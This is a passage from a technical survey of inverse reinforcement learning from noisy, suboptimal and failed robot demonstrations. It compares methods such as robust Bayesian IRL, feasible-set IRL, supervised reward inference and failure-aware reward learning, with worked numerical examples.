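| 9% | 5.20 | 45 |
| 10% | No upper limit | 50 |

The last column shows how data from another state can help. Suppose the arm sometimes carries two cans, so that a crash is twice as bad. With two cans, crashes should almost disappear if they reflect weak preferences, but continue at nearly the same rate if they are lapses.

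Another approach is to watch people do a task whose reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier studies that used such tasks to estimate features of a person's behaviour, including β. If an operator made 50 errors in 1,000 practice choices where the right action was obvious, that would suggest a lapse rate of 10%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 13%. This range is still too wide to determine the crash penalty, because the best-fitting gap is 4.1 at a lapse rate of 7% but has no upper limit at 10% or more.

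Choices between small risks and small benefits give more information about the size of a large penalty. If operators accept a 1% risk of a crash to save ten seconds but not to save two, they value avoiding a crash at between 200 and 1,000 seconds, assuming they know the risk. Ordinary demonstrations may contain few such choices, so the practitioner may have to set them up.

Other parts of a behaviour model can be wrong besides the lapse rate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses more generally how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

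### Random slips and shared errors in a small grid

An underestimated penalty does no harm in a task that never requires weighing a risk. In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) tested standard maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole trajectories, on a 25-cell grid. Each test used 200 simulated demonstrations and was repeated 100 times.

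When every step had the same chance of being random, the inferred reward led to the goal in every repeat until that chance reached 70%. It failed twice in 100 repeats at 70% and 17 times at 80%. When only some trajectories were faulty, with a wrong action at half of their steps, the inferred reward always led to the goal, even when 80% of the trajectories were faulty.

Errors shared by all the demonstrations did more damage. Perdikis altered the policy at a few randomly chosen state-action pairs and generated all 200 demonstrations from the altered policy. Some of the inferred rewards failed to lead to the goal even when each pair had only a 5% chance of being altered. This is likely because the altered policy kept returning to the same few cells, and the algorithm gave them a high reward for the extra visits.

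The numerical error in the reward predicted these failures poorly. It was at most about 35% with shared errors but reached 120% with random slips, which seldom stopped the planner from reaching the goal. The thesis provides little evidence about crashes, however, because the grid contained no hazards. The simulated demonstrators could also wander for up to 25,000 steps, so practically all of them would eventually have reached the goal.

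### A separate reliability for each action

Bayesian IRL inverts the Boltzmann model using Bayes' rule, usually with the same β for every action. In *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) instead replace β with a separate reliability βᵢ, between 0 and 1, for each recorded action i.

"Sparse" noise means that most demonstrations are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. Suppose the true reward gap between carrying on and crashing is 50. If a crash is given a reliability of 1, its probability is about 2 in 10²², so the algorithm would have to shrink its estimate of the gap to explain it. With a reliability of 0.01, the probability rises to 38%, and the crash has at most a hundredth of the influence on the estimate.

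If the algorithm could treat actions as unreliable without penalty, it could fit almost any reward by discounting every action that conflicts with it. A prior therefore penalizes low reliability, so a reward that requires discounting 5 actions will usually fit better than one that requires discounting 95.

Zheng and colleagues write the reliability as βᵢ = exp(−uᵢ²), so u = 0 means full reliability and a large positive or negative u means almost none. They give u a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−k|u|), which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The following table compares the Laplace and Gaussian priors for k = 1.2, with both curves set to the same height at zero, as in the experiments. Each figure is the prior density of u relative to that peak.

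| Reliability | Laplace prior | Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

The Gaussian prior penalizes slightly unreliable actions less than the Laplace prior does, but it makes a reliability of 0.01 about 14 times less plausible. With the Gaussian, the algorithm therefore tends to give a real outlier a middling reliability, so the outlier still distorts the reward.

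### Alternating between reliability and reward

The reliabilities depend on the reward and the reward depends on the reliabilities, so Zheng and colleagues estimate them in turn, using an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with a guess at the reward and compute the action-values under it.
2. For each recorded action, combine its probability under that reward with the Laplace prior to estimate its reliability.
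3. Re-estimate the reward, letting reliable actions count for more. A random walk samples many candidate reward functions, and the algorithm takes their mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward stops changing.

Step 2 has no exact solution. Zheng and colleagues rewrite the Laplace distribution as a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians with different variances, which makes the calculation easier to approximate by sampling. Their method needed fewer than 80 samples on average and usually converged within ten rounds. Step 3 can be slow because each candidate reward requires computing new action-values.

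If the starting guess for the reward happens to explain the failures, step 2 will mark the good actions as unreliable and step 3 will reinforce the error. Starting from several different guesses is a sensible precaution, though it multiplies the computation.

The algorithm can also assign one reliability to a whole trajectory, which suits a driver who takes a consistently bad route but not one who makes an isolated mistake. If a demonstration has 111 good steps and 5 bad ones, and the right action is better by 10 at every step, the best-fitting shared reliability is ln(111/5)/10 = 0.31, ignoring the prior. The good steps therefore lose most of their influence. Separate reliabilities for each step could be close to 0 for the five bad steps and near 1 for the others. But a single action provides little evidence of its reliability, especially when the alternatives are almost equally good.

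### Tests on simulated grids and Shenzhen taxis

The simulated tests used grids of various sizes. Each cell had a random cost, and the agent had to reach an exit at the lowest total cost. Zheng and colleagues generated 10% of the trajectories with an average reliability of 0.1 and the rest with an average of 0.9. They assigned one reliability to each trajectory and compared the Laplace version, the Gaussian version and ordinary Bayesian IRL.

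The Laplace version gave the most accurate rewards, ranked actions best, and separated the anomalous trajectories from the others most clearly. The Gaussian version came second, and ordinary Bayesian IRL performed poorly on every measure. The test conditions were favourable because the simulated errors followed the same formula that the algorithm uses. The anomalous agents were very noisy, but they did not share a bad habit or misjudge distances in the same direction.

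Zheng and colleagues then used real taxi records from Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments and more than 3,000 trajectories. They aimed to infer a hidden cost for each segment from the routes of drivers carrying passengers. In the training set, 10% of the trajectories came from empty taxis or showed obvious detours. The test set, 15% of the trajectories, contained no empty taxis.

Nobody knows the true cost of each segment, so the test measured how well the inferred costs predicted drivers' choices on unseen trips. The Laplace version did best, with negative log-likelihoods concentrated around 0.04, or a probability of about 96% for a driver's choice. It was also best at identifying empty taxis in training sets from four different days. Performance was not very sensitive to the strength of the prior, but could get worse when the prior was too strict about noise.

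These results show that the method can cope with real driving data, but driving an empty taxi is different from making a slip, because the driver is looking for passengers and may be choosing sensibly for that purpose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that sparse noise is common in real routing data, but they set the share of anomalous trips in the training set at 10%, so the experiment cannot show how common such trips are.

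The method also learns a separate reward for each state instead of using state features. This is manageable for 500 road segments but not for a robot arm with a camera, where states almost never repeat. The paper leaves the extension to features for future work.

### Unusual driving is not always wrong

Li, Shehab and colleagues (2022) apply a related idea to cars in *Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors*. According to Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method learns a common reward that describes how most drivers behave and identifies the outliers at the same time. Bastola and colleagues object that it relies on a threshold that has to be tuned for each application. A practitioner can use hand-labelled trajectories to choose the threshold, but has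 no obvious way to set it without labels.

Bastola and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrations are optimal. They add increasing amounts of noise to a driving policy, rank the resulting trajectories from worst to best, and learn a reward that reproduces the ranking. They use this reward and examples of trajectories that end in a hazard to train a detector. On more than 14,000 simulated trajectories, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.90.

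That test used simple rules to label trajectories as anomalous, for example if the car braked harder than a set limit. An emergency stop for a pedestrian would break the same rule. Discarding such outliers to clean a demonstration set would remove the behaviour that the policy most needs to learn.

### Keeping every reward that fits

All these methods select one reward or average over many, and they rely on whatever most of the data supports. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead ask the practitioner to specify how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal behaviour, then keep every reward consistent with those limits.

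The calculation starts from a demonstrator's occupancy, d(s, a), which is the share of time spent on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. The shares add up to 1. Under a reward r, the demonstrator's average reward is the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a) over all pairs, written r·d. The shortfall is the difference between the best achievable average and this one:

SubOpt(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d, with the maximum over all achievable occupancies d′

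If demonstrator k has a declared bound of b_k, the feasible rewards are those with

SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ b_k for every demonstrator k

Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards that none of them rules out. Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, so the bounds must use the same scale. In a small task, a linear programming solver can search the whole set efficiently because the conditions are linear in the rewards and auxiliary state values.

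The set of feasible rewards always includes some useless ones, such as a uniform reward, under which every demonstrator is optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that best separates the average demonstrator from a known bad policy, such as acting at random. They can also add comparisons between demonstrators, or penalise rewards that make unvisited state-action pairs attractive.

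### What happens when a bound is too tight

The choice between carrying on and crashing shows what the declared bound does. The two rewards now add up to 1, so the gap Δ lies between −1 and 1. If Δ is positive, an operator who crashes in 5% of choices falls short by 0.05Δ. If it is negative, crashing is the better action, and the operator falls short by 0.95|Δ|. The declared bound therefore leaves the following gaps:

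| Declared bound | Feasible gaps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only |
| 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.40 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 1 |
| 0.20 | −0.21 to 1 |
| 0.95 or more | −1 to 1 |

Suppose the true gap is 1. A bound of 0.05 keeps the true reward, and comparing candidates with a random baseline selects it. A bound of 0.02 excludes the true reward, and the same rule selects a gap of 0.40, which understates the harm of a crash by 60%. A bound of 0 forces the algorithm to treat a crash as no worse than carrying on. Bounds that are too loose are safer, but they rule out few candidate rewards.

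The recovery guarantees all assume that the bounds do not exclude the true reward, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment in which the bounds exclude it. A bound that is too tight may also be hard to notice. Because a uniform reward satisfies every possible bound, the basic linear program always has a solution, even when the declared bounds are wrong.

If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance on validation data. A hand-labelled sample can also provide a starting bound. If the intended reward were simply success, an operator who fails 10% of attempts would be at most 10 percentage points below the best possible success rate. With ten failures in a sample of 100, the plausible range for the true failure rate is 5% to 18%, so the bound should be based on 18%, converted to the method's reward scale.

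### When the feasible set recovers the right rewards

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on new state-action pairs and has a tight enough bound. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, a bound below 0.20/100 = 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks. Looser bounds may also shrink it, depending on the task.

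They measure success by how far the truly optimal behaviour d* can fall short under any feasible reward. A value of 0 means that the optimal behaviour is optimal under all of them. One guarantee limits this mismatch when the demonstrators are close to optimal:

mismatch ≤ min over (d, b) of ‖d − d*‖₁ + b

‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies, and (d, b) can be any weighted average of the demonstrators and their bounds. In the crash example with a bound of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The actual mismatch is 0.053, so the guarantee is somewhat loose.

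The other guarantee does not require a nearly optimal demonstrator. It limits the mismatch to δ if, for every reward that is wrong by more than δ, some demonstrator rules it out. Such a demonstrator has to meet two conditions:

- Under some correct reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is no more than δ below the declared bound.
- Switching from that correct reward to the wrong one raises the return of optimal behaviour by more than the demonstrator's own return.

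Together, these conditions push the demonstrator's shortfall above the bound, so the wrong reward is not feasible. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough, each showing the right behaviour in a different part of the task. This requires precise knowledge of their quality, because the useful bounds must lie within δ of the true shortfall but never below it.

### Where likelihood methods keep a constant error

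Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL stays wrong. In one, a demonstrator takes the right action 99% of the time and two others always take the wrong one. With β = 1 for everyone, the right action makes up 33% of choices, so the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.33/0.67) = −0.71, in favour of the wrong action. If the good demonstrator has a declared bound of 0.01 and the bad ones 1, the feasible gaps run from −0.01 to 1.

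Giving the bad demonstrators a smaller β helps, but enough of them will still outweigh the good one. With β = 0.01 for the bad demonstrators, 125 of them are enough to produce a gap of −0.5 or worse. Zheng and colleagues' method would probably fail here too, since it has no outside information that the majority is wrong. The feasible-set method succeeds because the practitioner supplies that information.

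Their case against learning from rankings is weaker. In their example, one demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second-best, and a fourth always takes the worst. The rankings correctly place the first three above the fourth, but the fitted reward makes the second-best action look best because the rankings include no comparison of the best demonstrator with the two mediocre ones. If the mediocre demonstrators hardly ever take the best action, adding one such comparison is enough for the fitted reward to rank the best action first.

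### Demonstrators who each know part of the task

In the main experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcut portals. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal, so none was close to optimal. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories and had a declared bound of 0.1. The table shows how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

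| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The version in which each demonstrator knows one portal is more interesting because it combines partial knowledge into a reward that suits none of the demonstrators. An equivalent robot dataset might have one operator who grasps well and another who places well. However, the simulated demonstrators made no accidental errors and only lacked knowledge of the other portals.

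Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested whether the learned model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. It did so in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, while maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%.

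That comparison gives the feasible-set method an advantage. That method's baseline answers replaced every tool name with "unknown", so its training objective penalised the same placeholder that the demonstrators used for their mistakes. The maximum-entropy method had no such baseline. Real failures rarely come with a matching set of purely bad examples, although labelled failures can provide some of the same information.

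### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues dispense with a formula for human error altogether. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), starts with tasks whose rewards are known and records how people or simulated agents behave in each. A neural network then learns to predict the reward from the behaviour:

1. One part of the network turns a few trajectories from a task into a list of numbers that represents the task.
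2. Another part takes this list and any state, and predicts the reward in that state.
3. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and the known reward, averaged over many tasks and states.
4. For a new task with an unknown reward, the network receives only the trajectories. Its predictions then serve as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The states with known rewards should cover every region a later policy might explore, including places the demonstrators never went. These states do not have to come from the trajectories.

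SRI handles consistent errors relatively well, although they cause the outlier-robust methods to fail. If operators always stop 5 cm to the left of the target, the network can learn that the target is 5 cm to the right of where they stop. In simulated reaching tasks, SRI did substantially better when the errors were systematic and reversible than when the demonstrations were extremely noisy.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, SRI's predictions approach the average reward given the observed behaviour, and that a policy optimised for this average earns the highest expected return available from that information. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training behaviour.

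Even a perfect SRI model cannot recover information that the behaviour does not contain. Suppose operators crash in 5% of choices whether the penalty for a crash is 10 or 100, and both penalties are equally common in the training tasks. The best prediction is then 55, which is wrong in every task. The lapse example has the same ambiguity, but here the training tasks provide the prior.

### How much data SRI needs

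In the robot experiments, simulated arms had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it. The arm circled the wrong position in the hardest demonstrations. The table shows how close the resulting policy came to the goal, from 0 (no progress) to 1 (exactly at the goal).

| Training data | Reach | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labelled states each | 0.87 | 0.77 |
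| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Behaviour cloning and two adversarial methods made no progress with the same demonstrations. SRI also worked when the arm in the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal without touching the object, scoring 0.82 on picking and placing. On an earlier grid benchmark, SRI recovered nearly all the available reward from six kinds of biased demonstrator, with and without added noise.

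The full training set had 128,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of 1,280 tasks. That is more than all the attempts in DROID, and someone would also have to know the reward in every task. Simulated agents can easily supply this much data, but their scripted errors may not resemble those of real operators. It might be more realistic to record the intended operators on fewer simulated practice tasks, and the results for reaching suggest this could be enough for simple goals.

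Most of SRI's failures came from gaps in the labelled states. The network sometimes predicted a high reward in a region that the training data did not cover, and the policy learned to go there instead of to the goal. The usual protection against such errors is to keep the policy close to the demonstrations, but this makes little sense when the demonstrations are wrong. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, or labelling more of the states it visits during training.

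## Learning what to avoid from failed demonstrations

Schwarzer and colleagues' policies went wrong in regions that their labelled states did not cover. Successful demonstrations leave a similar gap, because people who do a task well rarely enter the states that a robot should avoid. Failed demonstrations include those states, so if a practitioner knows which attempts failed, a learning algorithm can use them as evidence of what to avoid.

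### Learning from failures alone

In *Donut as I do* (2011), Grollman and Billard proposed a method for the extreme case in which every demonstration failed, and they gave a fuller account in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012). They argue that failed attempts show which movements not to repeat, that the right movement is probably nearby because the person was trying to succeed, and that the differences between attempts suggest how widely to search.

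Their robot chooses a velocity based on its current joint position. With successful demonstrations, it would fit a mixture of bell curves to the recorded positions and velocities, and move at the average velocity for its position. With failures, Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve with a "donut", the difference between two curves that have the same centre:

D(v) = 2 N(v; μ, σ_wide²) − N(v; μ, σ_narrow²)

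Here N is a normal distribution and μ is the average velocity in the failed attempts. At full strength, σ_wide is twice σ_narrow, so D is zero at μ and peaks about 1.9 σ_narrow on either side of it. The robot moves at a velocity where the mixture of donuts has a peak. If the attempt fails, the robot adds it to the data and tries again.

The donut is stronger where the demonstrators' attempts vary more, which leads the robot to try something else. Where the attempts agree, the donut becomes an ordinary bell curve and the robot copies them. This works if people agree on the parts they get right, but the robot would also copy a systematic operator error, because that produces agreement too.

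Grollman and Billard tested the method on two tasks that each used a single robot joint. In one, the robot had to knock a foam block from below so that it stood on end without toppling over. In the other, it had to launch a ball from a catapult into a basket. For each training set, members of their laboratory guided the robot through two failed attempts. Without any score to guide it, the robot needed 4.2 attempts on average to stand the block up (ten training sets) and 6.7 to hit the basket (three training sets).

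They also gave each attempt a score and compared the donut method with PoWER, an existing method that averages earlier attempts by score and adds random noise. The table shows the average number of attempts before success:

| Learner | Foam block | Ball and basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 4.3 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.6 |
| PoWER | 4.6 ± 2.2 | 11.0 ± 5.3 |
| Person | 5.2 ± 3.1 | 3.5 ± 1.7 |

The averages for the foam block are close, but the donut method was much more consistent.

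This approach did not extend well to tasks with more settings to adjust. Grollman and Billard developed a version for a simulated golf game and an abstract search task, with up to four settings to choose. On one difficult task with a single correct answer, for four of six people, searching around the person's last attempt was the fastest of the four approaches in their table. With one person's eight failures, a search that avoided them took about 274,000 attempts, while a search that ignored that they were failures took 13,000. Grollman and Billard concluded that the robot needs feedback on whether its attempts are improving. More recently, Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, trained a discriminator to reward behaviour that differs from past failures, and found it competitive with existing methods.

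### Matching successes and moving away from failures

Most demonstration sets contain some successes, which show the robot what to aim for. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses both successful and failed demonstrations. It extends maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe as the most popular form of IRL.

The standard method describes each trajectory by a list of features, φ, such as how often the can was dropped. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features. A policy with the same average features as the demonstrators then earns the same reward as they do, whatever the weights. Many policies may match these averages, so the method picks the most random one.

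IRL from failure adds a second comparison. As Osa and colleagues set it out, the method maximises

H(π) + Σₖ wₖ zₖ − (λ/2) Σₖ wₖ²

subject to two conditions:

- φ_π = φ_S, starting from where the successful demonstrations started
- φ_π − φ_F = z, starting from where the failed ones started

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and φ_π, φ_S and φ_F are the average features of the policy, the successes and the failures. The first condition makes the policy match the successes. The second defines zₖ as the gap between the policy and the failures on feature k. The middle term of the objective favours large gaps, and the last term stops the weights wₖ from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to wₖ to zero gives

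wₖ = zₖ / λ

The final reward adds these weights to those learned from the successes, so it penalizes features that appear more often in the failures than in the policy's trajectories.

Suppose the features are approaching the can, lifting it and dropping it. A success has features (1, 1, 0) and a failure has (1, 1, 1). A policy that matches the successes also has features (1, 1, 0), so z = (0, 0, −1). With λ = 0.5, the failure weights are (0, 0, −2). The method penalises only the drop, even though nobody labelled the step where the attempt went wrong.

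This depends on the policy already resembling the successes. An untrained policy might approach the can 20% of the time and never lift it, which gives z = (−0.8, −1, −1) and penalises all three features. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ and gradually reduce it. With λ = 10, the early penalties are at most 0.1, so the successes dominate until the policy has learned to approach and lift the can.

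The example also shows why it is a mistake to treat every step of a failed demonstration as bad. Suppose we label each step of a successful demonstration +1 and each step of a failed one −1, then average the labels for each feature. With 20 successes and 80 failures, approaching and lifting each get (20 − 80)/100 = −0.6, and dropping gets −1. Even with +1 for placing the can in the bin, a perfect attempt totals −0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = −0.2. An arm that never moves gets 0, so the best policy under this reward is to do nothing.

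IRL from failure needs features that distinguish failures from successes. If the only features were "approached", "lifted" and "opened the gripper", a success and a drop would both have the feature vector (1, 1, 1), and the failures would add no information. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, note that the method requires known features and success labels. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relax the need for known features by using a neural network for the reward, and take their failures from the agent's own attempts.

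In tests on simulated and real-robot data, IRL from failure converged faster and generalised better than the standard method, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. It may have generalised better because some failures started from positions that no successful demonstration covered, and so provided information about situations where the successes offered little.

### Failed grasps in virtual reality

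Xie, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn the features as well as the weights. They recorded people steering a simulated two-armed robot with virtual-reality controllers, and a physics engine judged whether each grasp was stable. Participants failed 33 of 120 attempts with a box-shaped object and 44 of 120 with a mug. Xie and colleagues observe that these accidental failures usually differed from successes only in the last few steps.

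The method starts from a condition for optimal behaviour. Let μ(s, a) be the expected total of each feature after taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let ω be the reward weights. If the demonstrated action a is the best one, then for every alternative a′

ωᵀ[μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)] ≥ 0

Each inequality rules out half of all possible weights, and the remaining half is called a half-space. For example, suppose that carrying on gives expected features of 0.9 for reaching the bin and 0.05 for a drop, while opening the gripper gives 0 and 1. Choosing to carry on then implies that 0.9 ω_bin − 0.95 ω_drop ≥ 0, and choosing to open the gripper implies the reverse inequality.

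Xie and colleagues compute these half-spaces for the successes, for the failures and for the current policy's choices in the same states. They then measure how similar the policy's half-spaces are to those of each group:

ΔU = similarity to successes − similarity to failures

The probability of a reward function increases with exp(β ΔU), in addition to the usual Boltzmann term. Steps that the two groups share, such as the approach, produce similar half-spaces that largely cancel. A random walk then samples candidate weights, and reinforcement learning updates the policy and the features as the weights change.

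Early in training, ΔU is unreliable and may favour the failures. A second version of the method adds a term proportional to the absolute value of ΔU and gradually reduces its strength to β. By the end of training, this term cancels the ΔU term if ΔU is negative, leaving ordinary Bayesian IRL. In principle, this prevents the method from ending up worse than one that ignores the failures.

The table shows the error in the reward earned by the learned behaviour, relative to successful human demonstrations. The total number of demonstrations was the same for each ratio, and the last two methods received only the successes.

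| Method | Box, equal successes and failures | Box, 4 to 1 | Mug, equal | Mug, 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With failures, second version | 0.90% | 0.84% | 3.95% | 2.53% |
| With failures, first version | 1.30% | 0.82% | 5.88% | 3.93% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 4.33% | 4.13% | 6.10% | 6.04% |
| Bayesian IRL | 8.00% | 7.20% | 9.67% | 9.09% |

Using the failures gave lower errors in every column, although the first version only slightly outperformed maximum-entropy IRL on the mug when half the demonstrations had failed. Xie and colleagues measured errors in reward and did not report the share of grasps that succeeded. They also defined the true reward from the regions that successful demonstrations visited, so the test measures similarity to those demonstrations more than skill at grasping.

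*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2016) addresses the lack of data in low-reward regions more directly. A Gaussian process predicts the reward in one state from the rewards in similar states. The paper's version gives each demonstration a proficiency value, so a single model can generate both good and bad demonstrations. According to Xie and colleagues, the method shows promise in grid worlds, but such approaches are hard to apply to tasks as complex as robot grasping.

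### Finding the states that caused the failure

A practitioner may want to keep an existing policy and only prevent it from repeating particular accidents. Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, learn a safety function for this purpose. The function h(x) should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Each demonstration has a label for how safe it was overall, but nobody labels the individual states. The main part of the optimisation is to minimise

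‖h‖ + C Σ ξⱼ

subject to

- h(x) ≥ r_safe in every state from a safe demonstration
- h(xⱼ) ≤ r_fail + ξⱼ in every state from a failed one

The slack variables ξⱼ allow exceptions to the second condition, and C sets the penalty for them. Suppose r_safe is 0.5 and r_fail is −0.5. A state that appears in both safe and failed demonstrations must have h of at least 0.5, so it needs a slack of at least 1, while a state that appears only in failures can satisfy the condition with no slack. States with little slack are therefore suspected of being unsafe. A further condition uses the robot's dynamics to limit how quickly h may fall along successful demonstrations, so that a filter can use h to correct unsafe commands in real time.

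In a two-dimensional simulation, a robot had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The failed demonstrations stopped at the point of collision, but the learned unsafe region still matched the obstacle. The evidence is preliminary, and Prabhakar and Billard plan to test the method on a wheelchair.

Their map also showed an area as less safe than it was, because only failed demonstrations had passed through it. The same error would occur if an operator took an unusual but sound route and then dropped the can for another reason. The method also struggles when the cause of a failure is invisible. If a loose grip looks the same as a firm one, the carrying states appear in both successful and failed demonstrations, and the method marks them all as safe.

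### Blaming the later steps

When nobody knows which step caused a failure, its timing gives a clue. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, define a trap state as one from which the goal is out of reach whatever the agent does, such as after a robot pushes an object off a table. They assume that every failed trajectory ends in a trap state and that later states are more likely to be traps. Each state at step t of a trajectory with T steps receives the weight

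w(t) = 1 − [1 − (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1)]ᵗ

The constant α controls how much more weight later states receive than earlier ones. States in successful trajectories receive the label +w(t), which increases with t because later states are closer to the goal, and states in failed trajectories receive −w(t). A neural network learns to predict these labels, and its output serves as the reward.

With T = 100 and α = 0.1, the weights are as follows:

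| Step | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 0.67 |
| 75 | 1.00 |

The approach to the can therefore receives almost no blame, but neither does a bad grasp at step 30 that causes a drop at step 75. Time weighting suits failures that come soon after the mistake, or recordings that stop soon after it.

Unequal numbers of successes and failures can still distort the learned reward. If 10 successes and 90 failures all pass through a late state whose weight is 1, the network learns a reward of (10 − 90)/100 = −0.8 for that state, even if it lies on the only route to the goal. Balancing the two groups during training would avoid this.

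The method starts with only successful demonstrations. It trains a reward, then a policy, and adds the policy's failed attempts to the data for the next round. Li and colleagues tested it on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table shows average returns on four of these tasks. SASR also uses failures, and the last column shows the best of four methods that learn only from successes.

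| Task | TW-CRL | SASR | Best without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 273 | 193 | 208 |
| Maze with traps, first version | 253 | 196 | 160 |
| Maze with traps, second version | 201 | 64 | 114 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | −35 | −97 | −76 |

TW-CRL had the highest return on seven of the eight tasks and practically tied for first on the eighth. On six tasks, SASR did worse than the best method that didn't use failures, so access to failures doesn't guarantee a better policy.

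In an ablation on the two mazes with traps, replacing the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1, which treats the whole failure as bad, slowed learning and lowered the final return, particularly in the second maze. Training the reward on successes alone also slowed learning and slightly lowered returns compared with using both groups. These are some of the cleanest comparisons of keeping and discarding failures, because the rest of the method stayed the same. However, all the failures came from the agent itself. Human accidents could be less useful, because they may not match the policy's typical mistakes.

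### Telling the policy which actions were good

All the methods so far turn failures into a penalty. A cloned policy can use them in a simpler way, by receiving a label as an extra input. If Iᵢ says whether step i was good or bad, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, Iᵢ; θ)

The policy learns to imitate both kinds of action, with a label to distinguish them. When the robot is deployed, the label is always set to "good".

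Near the bin's edge in the earlier example, plain cloning drops the can 83% of the time. With correct labels, a label-conditioned policy that can set its probabilities freely would never drop it when given the "good" label. Filtering out the bad steps would give the same result. Any advantage of conditioning over filtering must therefore come from what a neural network shares between the two labels. The network can still learn from a failed demonstration how to recognise the can, move the arm smoothly and predict how the gripper behaves.

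Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a study from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, use this approach in a large robot policy. They object to weighted cloning because it discards or heavily down-weights much of the data, which makes it a kind of filter. Their training method, RECAP, has three stages:

1. Run the policy on the task, label each attempt by its outcome, and let a person step in to correct some mistakes.
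2. Train a value function on all the data so far. It predicts how many steps remain before success, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means that the task is complete.
3. Use the value function to label actions as good or bad, and train the policy on everything with the label as an input.

The labels come from each action's advantage, calculated as

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state)

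Suppose the rewards over 50 steps total −0.05 on the value function's scale. If the value rises from −0.50 to −0.40 over those steps, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.05. If the robot instead drops the object and the value falls to −0.60, the advantage is −0.15. A sound approach before a drop can therefore still be labeled good, which a single label for the whole trajectory would not allow.

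RECAP can also push the policy further than the labels alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action is an improvement is proportional to π(a | s, good) / π(a | s), where the denominator is the policy without a label. The improved policy is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × [π(a | s, good) / π(a | s)]^β

With β = 1, this is the policy with the label set to "good". A larger β exaggerates the difference between the labelled and unlabelled policies. If there are two actions and the right one has a probability of 50% without the label and 75% with it, β = 2 raises the probability to 90%.

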